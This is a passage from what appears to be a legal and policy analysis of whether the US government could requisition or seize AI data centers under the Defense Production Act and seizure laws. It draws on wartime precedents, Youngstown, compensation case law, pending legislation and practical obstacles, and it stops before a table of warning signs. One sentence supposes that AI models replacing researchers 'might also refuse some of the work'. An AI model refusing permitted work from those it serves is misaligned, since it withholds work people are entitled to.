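Companies had slightly more notice when a strike preceded the seizure. In the 36 labor seizures for which Frankfurter's table gives usable dates for both the latest strike and the seizure, the median gap was about 11 days. The government acted within a week in 13 of these cases, but it did not seize the Toledo, Peoria & Western Railroad until 83 days after the strike there began.

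Most disputes with early warning signs did not end in seizure. The War Department made its interest known in about 1,100 labor disputes in the first half of 1941, but the government seized only one plant in that period, North American Aviation's. In July 1941 the War Department told its ordnance chief to be ready to run the Western Cartridge Company, which then made enough concessions to avert a strike. That November the department debated sending troops to coal mines owned by steel companies, but Roosevelt persuaded both sides to accept arbitration.

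The War Department's preparations in 1943 gave reason to expect more seizures, but no way to predict when they would come or which companies would be next. That August, the department reorganized its seizure procedures and issued a manual for the officers who would run plants. The government made only one seizure between late June and the end of October, and another agency carried it out. The War Department then made 25 in the next 21 months.

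### Railroads and data centers

A rail network and a large data center both concentrate expensive equipment that many users share, but unified control gave the railroads a benefit that it mostly wouldn't give data centers. Most lines used the same track gauge, so McAdoo could send a freight car almost anywhere. AI data centers use different chips and software, so engineers often have to adapt a model before they can run it on another company's machines.

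Chips also lose value much faster than railroad equipment. Suppose the chips in the example cluster have a useful life of five years and a locomotive 25. If both lose value at a constant rate, a 26-month seizure uses up about 43% of the chips' value, or $1.5 billion, but only 9% of the locomotive's. A seizure as short as North American Aviation's would use up about $44 million of the chips' value. The railroads' rent formula would also work poorly for an AI company, because a fast-growing company may have earned almost nothing three years earlier, and a new data center has no past income at all.

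The government would have less power over the staff. Most wartime strikers wanted their old jobs on better terms, and they usually went back to work once the government took over. Officials could also threaten those who did not. During a 1944 dispute at San Francisco machine shops, the government canceled workers' draft deferments and gasoline rations. AI engineers who objected to a seizure could resign, and there is now no draft to threaten them with. The technicians who keep the example cluster's power and cooling running might well stay, but they could not do the developer's research.

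McAdoo could order new locomotives from American factories and fuel them with American coal, but an official who took over the example cluster would depend on foreign factories for replacement chips. If those supplies stopped, the existing chips would keep working, but the government could not expand the cluster or replace many of the chips that failed.

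## What the Constitution, the courts and Congress allow

The Supreme Court never decided whether President Roosevelt could seize a plant without a statute authorizing it. In 1952, after President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills, the Court faced the question of whether a president had that power.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it unless the government let them charge more for steel, so the union called a nationwide strike for April 9. The defense secretary warned that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers fighting in Korea. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take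 possession of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf.

Truman could have tried three statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to halt a strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over his veto, and the union had already postponed its strike for more than 80 days. Section 18 of the military draft law covered plants that failed to fill military orders. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but government lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

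In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, argued that Truman was only carrying out military programs that Congress had approved and that needed steel. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

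### Jackson's three categories

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", as Jackson called it, the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
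3. The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he or she wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

Suppose a president orders the defense secretary to take over the example cluster for a year. If Congress had passed a law allowing the government to seize data centers, the order would fall in the first category. The companies could still demand payment and fair procedure, and the developer might have a First Amendment claim, but they would probably not get the cluster back.

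If the order cited section 18 or another existing seizure law, a court would first have to decide whether that law covers a data center. If it does not, the order would probably fall into the third category, because Congress set conditions for seizures and the president would have ignored them.

Without a statute, the government would argue that a seizure falls in the second category. It could say that Congress has never considered AI clusters and so has never refused the power to seize them. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. No statute expressly allowed the suspension, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

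The cloud company would have the better argument. Congress let the president's general requisition power expire but kept several narrower laws. That looks much more like the situation in 1952 than like a long history of Congress accepting such presidential action. Even a war might not make the order lawful. Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency, but only where Congress had not set a procedure, and Title 10 already has one for taking plants when war is imminent.

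### The major questions doctrine

A president who cites the Defense Production Act has a stronger legal position than Truman had in *Youngstown*, but still has to show that the Act allows the particular order. A company challenging the order might invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for any power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an old, rarely used section of the Clean Air Act did not let regulators shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

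The Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the 1977 emergency powers law, which lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this power did not include tariffs. Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine, although Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a use of it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

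A company could draw several parallels with the tariff case. The power to allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary is about as general as the power to regulate imports. Officials have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, and control over most of the country's AI compute would matter a great deal to the economy. The most persuasive parallel is that Congress wrote separate seizure laws with conditions and rules on payment, just as it had written separate tariff laws with limits on rates and duration that the emergency law lacked. If the president could use allocation to take all of a cluster's capacity for any length of time, the seizure laws would hardly be needed.

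The government would answer that Congress wrote the Act to direct industry, a point Rozenshtein accepts. Section 101 expressly grants the power to compel contracts and allocate facilities, so no one has to infer either power from a vague verb. The history also helps the government more than it did with tariffs. Officials rationed steel, copper and aluminum under the Defense Production Act within a year of its passage, whereas no president before Trump had used the 1977 law to impose tariffs.

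The doctrine probably would not affect a rated order for a tenth of the cluster, and it might not stop a set-aside during a real shortage. It could matter for an allocation that worked like a seizure, or for an order to build a new kind of model. But a company that relied on the doctrine alone would start with three votes. It would do better to lead with the wording of section 101 and the separate seizure laws, because that kind of argument won six votes in the tariff case.

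### How quickly a court could act

The steel companies went to court at once, but one judge refused them a temporary order on April 9, the day after the seizure. Another judge, David Pine, ordered the government out of the mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. By the time the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on June 2, the government had held the mills for 55 days.

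In 55 days the example cluster provides 132 million chip-hours, worth $330 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. At 40% utilization it could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. If the government had the staff and software, it could therefore finish a large training run before losing the case.

A modern court might move faster. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win and that it faces harm that money cannot repair. The cloud company could struggle to show such harm if the government is paying the market price. The developer could make a stronger case, since no later payment would recover six months lost to its rivals.

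In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges may not review how a president uses discretion that a statute grants. Section 101 lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate", so a company would gain little by arguing that the Pentagon didn't need the chips. It could still argue that the order went beyond the Act. An order signed by the commerce secretary would be easier to challenge, because the general law on reviewing agency decisions covers the secretary but not the president.

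### What the government would owe the owner

An owner who accepts that a seizure was lawful can sue for just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, usually in the Court of Federal Claims, but may wait years for the money. Courts have generally refused compensation for seizures that officials had no authority to make, so an owner who thinks a seizure was unlawful is better off seeking an injunction. Justice Black cited this as a reason for ruling on the steel seizure immediately.

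The government would still have to pay if it left the cloud company's staff in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court found a taking even though the mine's managers had kept running it during federal control. The award was small because the mine was already losing money.

An owner can receive more if the seizure destroys part of its business. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for more than three years. The owner had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the company could claim for the lost value of its customer routes as well as rent for the building and machines. A small cloud company with a single site could make the same claim. Amazon could move many customers to other data centers, so its claim would be smaller.

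The fair rental for the example cluster starts from the market price of its output. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, a year's 876 million chip-hours are worth $2.19 billion. If the government paid for the electricity itself, its cost would come off the rental. At 150 megawatts, the site uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $79 million at an assumed $60 each. That would leave a rental of about $2.1 billion before any deduction for staff.

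Compensation could be hard to set if military demand had caused the shortage. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a tugboat taken during World War II could not claim the part of its price that came from the government's own need for boats. If Pentagon orders had raised the price of a chip-hour from $2.50 to $4, the cloud company might receive only $2.50. The difference over a year would be $1.3 billion.

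A cloud company would have a weaker claim to compensation for capacity left idle under a set-aside. The government would say it had regulated the chips without taking them, and courts would then consider how much the company lost and what it could reasonably have expected. If half of a 20% set-aside went unsold, the company would lose 10% of the cluster's revenue, and courts have often refused compensation for much larger losses.

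### What the developer and its customers could claim

In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the steel plate that the Allegheny Steel Company would produce in 1918. It told the company not to supply Omnia Commercial, which had a valuable contract to buy plate below the market price, and threatened to take over the whole plant if it did so. Omnia sued the government for its loss. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923) that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had appropriated the steel but had only frustrated the contract.

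An AI developer that buys computing time from a cloud company is in much the same position as Omnia. If the government takes the cluster, the developer loses its training run and perhaps many of its users, but the government has taken only the cloud company's property.

A developer that leases particular machines might do better. In the same war, the government requisitioned all the electricity a Niagara Falls power company could produce, cutting off the water that a paper mill leased from the company's canal. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court ordered payment to the mill because its right to the water was property. Suppose the developer had leased all 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, and the market price was $2.50. It could claim the 50-cent difference, or $438 million a year, and the cloud company would claim the other $1.75 billion. Neither payment would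 cover the profits the developer had hoped to make from its next model.

The developer could make a separate claim for its model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about secret pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If officials copied and used the weights, the developer could demand their value, though a court would find it very hard to estimate the value of a model that might be out of date within a year.

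The developer's customers, such as a hospital or bank that used the model, have no property interest in the chips, so their claims against the government would almost certainly fail under *Omnia*. They might sue the developer, but many contracts excuse failures caused by a government order.

| | Rated order for a tenth, for a year | 20% set-aside for a year, half unsold | Possession of the whole cluster for a year |
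|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $219 million under the contract | $219 million for hours sold; weak claim for the rest | About $2.1 billion in rent |
| Developer buying computing time | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government |
| Developer leasing particular machines | Perhaps the value of the lost lease | Perhaps the value of the lost lease | Any value of the lease above its cost |
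| Developer's customers | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government |

A company can also lose money because of what it produced under an order. The chemical company Hercules paid about $18.8 million toward a settlement with Vietnam veterans over Agent Orange, which it had made partly under orders backed by the Defense Production Act. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the company, finding no promise in the contracts to cover such claims. A developer ordered to supply a model for targeting would therefore want an express indemnity before delivering it. Another law lets the Pentagon grant one for unusually hazardous work.

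### Limits on the money

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending or committing money that Congress has not provided. Section 303 exempts Title III purchases from many contracting rules, but not from this law. Congress currently authorizes $133 million a year for the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it has often appropriated far more. At $6 million a day, $133 million would rent the example cluster for 22 days. An agency that places a rated order can pay for it from its own budget, and the Pentagon's budget is much larger.

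The stopgap law that funds the government until December 11 also bars agencies from starting or resuming a project that had no funding in fiscal 2026, GovCon Wire reports. A new program to run a seized data center would presumably break that rule unless officials could fit it into an existing program.

These limits restrain purchases more effectively than seizures. If a court awards compensation, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that needs no new vote in Congress. Officials could in theory seize the cluster first and let a court order compensation later. Anyone who planned this would risk violating the Antideficiency Act, but prosecutors seem never to have charged anyone under its criminal provisions.

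Congress could close that gap by forbidding the use of any funds to take over a data center, since even a seizure without compensation requires staff and electricity. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a similar restriction that lawmakers were considering in early December 2026. That Democratic proposal could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying for other military needs.

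### What H.R. 7688 would change in Title I

The main proposal to amend the Act is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688). Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February with cosponsors from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would make only part of Title I depend on a declared emergency or disaster, although the Congressional Research Service's summary suggests a broader condition. The bill adds the condition to section 101(b), which covers controlling a civilian market, but not to section 101(a), which authorizes rated orders. Routine rated orders would therefore probably continue in peacetime.

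The condition would be easy to meet anyway, and Congress can end a national emergency only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. The controls would still have to "address" the emergency, so an old declaration about sanctions on a foreign government might not support an allocation of AI chips.

Two other changes in the bill could restrict an allocation more. The bill would limit control of a civilian market to one year, or about 18 months if the president personally told Congress that an extension was essential. It would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defense. That would give a company slightly more to argue in court, though judges would probably still defer to the president.

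The time limit might not apply to cloud computing. The bill keeps the word "material" in section 101(b), so the government could still argue that computing time is a service, not a material, and that controlling it requires neither an emergency nor an end date. Adding "services and facilities" to that subsection would rule out this argument.

One clause in the bill would let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Officials might try to use this clause to suspend a supplier's right to refuse buyers who reject its regular terms, which was Anthropic's best protection under Commerce's rules in February. Commerce can already override that right by directing a company to accept an order, but with this clause another department with Title I authority might claim the same power.

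### What it would change in Title III

The bill would give Congress more information about Title III spending but less say over it. Section 303 spending above $50 million now requires an act of Congress. Under the bill, only spending above $100 million would face a requirement, and that would be written notice, though the president could no longer waive the requirements. The bill would also move several decisions away from the president. A member of an interagency committee would make the formal findings, and the treasury secretary would take over the fund from the defense secretary.

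The fund could carry over $2 billion from one year to the next instead of $750 million. At $35,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy 57,000 chips, a little over half of the example cluster.

For the first time, the Act would have rules on government shareholdings:

- The government could not use section 303 to buy shares if it would end up with 15% or more of a company.
- The fund's manager would first have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms.
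- The government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

These rules would not have applied to the government's stake in Intel, which it acquired under other laws. A Senate committee has proposed separate limits on the Pentagon's shareholdings, including an oversight board and briefings to Congress, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

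Under the bill, every Title III loan would give the government a lien on the borrower's property that ranks ahead of all others. For example, a cloud company might owe banks $2 billion secured on its chips, borrow another $500 million under the Act and then fail. If the chips sold for $1.5 billion, the banks would normally take all of that money today, but under the bill the government would take its $500 million first. Banks would probably forbid their borrowers to accept these loans, so the change could make the loans safer for taxpayers but of little use to cloud companies.

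The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) changes the limit on purchase commitments from "not more than 10 years" to "more than 10 years". The drafters probably wanted to permit longer contracts, but read literally, the change would forbid contracts of 10 years or less.

Other bills on the Act are narrower, with the index of the Congressional Record listing proposals on skilled labor, medical supplies and housing. The Senate housing bill would require the president to declare an emergency and invoke the Act, so an emergency requirement might do little to restrain the Act's use.

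### The bill in December 2026

In June, Davidson tried to attach H.R. 7688 to the annual defense authorization bill through the amendment he sent to the House Rules Committee. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the watchdog group POGO. Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described H.R. 7688 as a separate pending bill with no Senate counterpart, which suggests the House had left Davidson's text out. A vote to bring the Senate's own defense bill to the floor failed, 50 to 46.

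On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing the defense bill, a farm bill and another stopgap as a single package, Rosenberg and Rainey report. Thune said the text might come out that weekend. Negotiators could include all of H.R. 7688, only a new expiry date for the Defense Production Act, or neither. Congress used the previous year's defense bill to extend the Act, so a simple extension seems the most likely result. If the extension ran as long as the stopgap, the next deadline might be March 31, the date the administration has reportedly suggested, according to Trapnell.

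If H.R. 7688 does not pass by January 3, it expires with the current Congress and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, but the bill has a reasonable chance of being revived because it has Democratic cosponsors and the committee vote was unanimous.

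## Whether a government would gain from seizing compute

A government that won every argument in court would still have to decide whether the machines were worth taking. The Defense Production Act and the seizure laws can look like a latent route to state control of AI, which officials could take quickly in an emergency. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Frontier AI depends on compute, which is scarce and belongs to a few companies.
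2. American law reaches that compute.
3. A government that controlled the compute could control the AI.
4. In a serious enough crisis, officials would think the gain worth the cost.

### Few owners but many machines

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulators can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies because frontier developers need huge, visible, expensive infrastructure and chips from concentrated supply chains. These facts would also help a government that wanted control, since it could reach most frontier AI development with about ten orders.

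AI developers agree that compute is scarce. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer warned congressional leaders of a "strategic compute shortage" in the federal government (Lehane, 2026). Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. Both companies want Washington to help expand supply, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

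Seizing one cluster would achieve little. The example cluster draws 150 megawatts, and 50 gigawatts, Anthropic's figure, would power about 333 clusters of that size, so taking one would give the government 0.3% of the total. To dominate the field, the government would have to take over many sites at once or control the companies that own them.

Finished models can also spread without large clusters. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that model weights can travel around the world within hours. jhallard expects that a model the government obtained and left unchanged would fall behind the frontier within a quarter, and that within a year it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home. These points weaken the case for controlling existing models through compute, but developers still need very large clusters to train the next ones.

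### Whether the law reaches far enough

The premise about the law is well supported if the government only wants to buy compute. Rated orders cover chips and probably computing time, and an allocation could go further in a real shortage. The president's power to take possession of a data center is much less certain. Rozenshtein wrote that the legal answer in Anthropic's case depends on what the government demands, and the same is true of hardware.

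A proponent of the latent route could reply that the government doesn't need to possess the compute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Such a project might use so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result would resemble nationalization, although the government would not own the other companies.

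That could work, but existing law would make it slow and expensive. Commerce would need a defense program that could use the chips, because its rules do not let it reserve them just to keep them from others. The government would also have to pay for the time it used. Renting 50 clusters like the example would cost about $110 billion a year at $2.50 per chip-hour.

Congress could provide the money and a new seizure law together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, an independent government project and a public-private partnership as options, but it does not assume that current law is enough. It leaves open which legal pathways could bring other developers into a national project and how the government could prohibit projects that refused to comply.

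### What a seized cluster needs besides chips

Suppose officials lawfully control the example cluster and want to train a frontier model on it. The table shows what they could try to obtain by an order under existing law.

| Need | What an order could compel | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Perhaps use of the model, through a compelled contract | Delivery of the file itself |
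| Engineers | Services that their company sells | Any particular person's presence or effort |
| Software | Products that companies already sell | The developer's private training code |
| Electricity | Priority for equipment and energy supplies | New power plants within months |
| Spare parts | Deliveries from American suppliers | Deliveries from foreign factories |
| New chips | First place in American companies' queues | More production in Taiwan or South Korea |

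Priority orders would probably help most with electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a 7.4-gigawatt national cluster, about 49 times the size of the example. Very large power plants have taken around five years to build, but Epoch AI thinks the government could instead concentrate gas-fired capacity that companies already plan to install in 2027, at a cost of about $8 billion, and use the Act to move its orders forward.

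The national cluster would need the equivalent of 84% of those 8.8 gigawatts, much of which is already destined for data centers. The government would therefore mostly be taking electricity from private clusters to run its own. This would be hard to avoid because the United States added only 51 gigawatts of generating capacity from all sources in 2024, according to OpenAI (2025), while China added 429.

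If 5% of the example cluster's chips failed each year, the operators would need 5,000 replacements, or about 14 a day, at a yearly cost of $175 million. The government could easily afford that in normal times, but a war over Taiwan, which would be one of the most likely reasons for a seizure, would cut off the supply. Without replacements, the cluster would lose about a tenth of its chips in two years.

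*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of a possible national program, warns that American data centers rely on key components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise. Rated orders under the Defense Production Act do not bind the Chinese manufacturers.

**Weights and software.** A copy of the weights would let officials run the current model. To make a better one, they would also want the developer's datasets, training methods and testing tools. Even a rival lab might struggle to use these, because improvements designed for one model's architecture may not fit another's. jhallard adds that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so it isn't in any file that officials could seize.

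### Whether employees would stay

No order under the Act can make an engineer keep working. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, and American courts do not normally force people to perform employment contracts. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

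Researchers at the leading labs can also afford to leave. jhallard, who worked at one, writes that a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many care more about the mission than about further pay.

In jhallard's imagined escalation between the government and Anthropic, employees work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write documents to protect themselves, but they don't quit en masse. Three or four important people then leave over a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe, and the company has to reorganize around the gaps. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

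That is a thought experiment based on one person's experience, but some evidence supports the underlying claim. Meta had plenty of chips and hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the top American labs. If a rich company could not assemble a working team by offering high pay, a government would probably find it harder to do so by compulsion. Meta may have had other problems, though, so its experience is only suggestive.

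The government would have some influence over researchers through immigration law, because many of them need visas. Officials could speed up renewals for people who joined a favored company. Threatening to refuse renewals would be riskier, since a researcher who had to leave the country might join a foreign lab. Security clearance requirements could also exclude foreign citizens whom the project needed.

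The best counterargument is that labs may soon need fewer people. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second would be much easier to control, because the government has long dealt with defense contractors' executives. An administration might therefore do less damage by waiting to take control.

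Automation would not remove the problem entirely, because a government with fewer researchers would depend more on the models that replaced them, and it has no clear power to take the models' weights. The models might also refuse some of the work. For now, officials who control compute could readily halt a developer's work but would struggle to continue it.

### Forecasts of a government project

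Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a crisis would lead the government to intervene. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to become so important to military power that officials would not leave it to startups. He also thought that private companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that the government would need a proper chain of command for decisions about safety.

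Aschenbrenner thought the government was more likely to use defense contracts or a joint venture with cloud companies and AI labs than to rely on seizure, though he considered literal nationalization possible. In his scenario, the labs would more or less "voluntarily" merge, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. If they did not agree to the limits on leaving, the government would need a new law and perhaps also have to make a constitutional argument, which it would probably lose.

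His main analogy is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States went from inaction to shutting down much of the country within weeks. The pandemic shows that a frightened government can act very fast, but it is weaker evidence that officials would seize companies. Baker counts only 18 uses of the Act to direct raw materials to vaccines and treatments in the second half of 2020. The government spent trillions of dollars in the same emergency, so the closest historical parallel to his forecast is the government making very large purchases.

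Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was running an investment fund and that investors credited him with unusual foresight. So far, his political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 21, 2026 no labs had merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the government had not used the Act for such a project. Some of the forecast dates are still one or two years away.

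*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a more direct use of the Act. In the story, officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI developer, in February 2027. Technology executives advise the president that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the company's defense contract.

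In one of the scenario's two endings, the president later uses the Act to shut down the most advanced projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals. Most of the rivals' compute goes to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to about 50%. This avoids most of the practical problems of a seizure, because the chips go to a company that already has the weights, software and staff.

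The legal basis is much weaker. Under Title I, the government could give OpenBrain's military work priority at a rival's data center and use an allocation to reserve time for it. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, so the government could not use it to force the rivals to sell their machines. The Commerce Department's rules also require it to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which would be hard to reconcile with closing five companies' projects to benefit a sixth.

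### Control through shares, contracts and export rules

Others expect the government to settle for influence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* compares AI with nuclear technology and space launch, and predicts that the state will control strategic uses without owning the underlying science. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it holds shares or enters profit-sharing partnerships.

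The soft kind is already well advanced outside frontier AI. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government had bought stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and regards the purchases as bids for control. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior officials had discussed stakes in major AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that his company might voluntarily give the government shares. Such stakes would be the government's first direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*.

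Compulsory transfers would be much harder. The Nation (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, a stake he estimates could be worth $7 trillion. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that taking the shares without payment would probably violate the Fifth Amendment. Paying for them could cost almost as much as the entire 2025 federal budget.

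Some advocates on the left want full public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) hope that public models would serve democratic values over profit (Sanders here is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator). In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to expropriate AI companies without rescuing their owners. The Act would help little with either proposal. A bankruptcy might make a public purchase cheap, but a confiscation would need a new law and would face the same constitutional objection as the senator's plan.

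Officials can also pressure companies without owning anything. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the government using export controls and tariffs to extract payments from companies such as Nvidia and influence their investments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses export controls as an existing way to influence access to frontier models. The administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model without taking any of its chips.

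Contracts can give officials more than a seizure would. According to Lehane's letter, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a government supercomputer. The government had both the machines and a frontier model without compelling anyone.

A seizure could also harm more than the company that lost its machines. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions in AI data centers can endanger vital national functions, because federal agencies increasingly rely on AI. Investors might hesitate to fund new clusters if they thought the government could take them. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, so a takeover that delayed the leading lab by half a year could use up most of that lead.

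These drawbacks matter less if officials believe the alternative is losing a war. A president might also act on bad advice or under pressure to do something visible, and seize a cluster even though a contract would have worked better. A government might therefore plausibly seize compute in a crisis, but the case that it would benefit from doing so is weaker.

### What the shortages of 2026 showed

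The administration had a chance to use the Act on compute in 2026. After the conflict with Iran strained stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National, it used the Act to let weapons suppliers cooperate. It also used the Act to finance energy projects. According to a New York Times report that Lehane cites, US intelligence agencies were short of AI chips at about the same time, and the White House approved $9 billion to help them catch up. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $9 billion would rent about four example clusters for a year.

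Lehane asked Congress for more of this kind of help. He wanted a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators under government control, which he compared to the national oil reserve. His letter did not mention the Act. OpenAI would benefit if the government bought machines to run its models, but the letter is still a sign that a leading developer and the White House both saw the shortage as a problem to solve with money.

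No official appears to have publicly proposed using the Act to seize or allocate compute that year. The president's memorandum on the April energy determination does not mention data centers, though a local news site, the Sheridan Express, described the determination as covering them. The lack of proposals is only weak evidence that the government would leave these powers unused, because agencies could still buy what they needed. Officials might act differently if no chips were for sale.

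The closest case involved Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage to get him back, according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. A Pentagon official told Cook that the discussions "never happened".

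The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act does not let the president choose a company's executives. But an unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could use the Act to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects.

That threat would have been weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia could have charged its usual price for a rated order of standard AI chips. An order for special military products would have hurt its profits more.

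President Trump said he had spoken to Nvidia's board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. If that is true, the administration influenced the leadership of the most important AI chip company within two weeks, without an order, a payment or a seizure.

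## Steps that would be visible before a requisition

The public learned of the reported Pentagon talks about Nvidia on November 26, three days after the board brought Huang back. Anyone who wants warning of a compute requisition needs signs that appear beforehand.

### What makes a sign useful

A useful sign is public, appears early enough for people to act on it, and is much more likely to appear if a requisition is coming than if it is not. Few signs meet the third condition, because governments deal with chips, data centers and electricity for many ordinary reasons.

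Routine rated orders fail the first and third tests. Agencies place about 360,000 ratings a year, and Haynes Boone thinks the rating system probably affects more government contractors than any other part of the Act. Officials would place about as many in a year when nobody was considering a seizure. Usually only the buyer and its suppliers see the rating. Even a rated order for computing time might be routine, because the Pentagon may already rate its cloud contracts along with the rest of its procurement.

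Energy subsidies are public and early, but they also fail the third test. A government would want more electricity for data centers whether or not it planned to take them over. In June 2022 the Biden administration issued similar determinations, which also covered transformers and grid parts, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The government did not seize data centers afterward. Much of the 2026 money is for fossil fuels, including the refinery support described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

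### Ten signs and their status

The table lists ten signs, roughly in the order a cautious government might take the steps. "None known" means no example has become public, although officials could take some of these steps without publishing anything.

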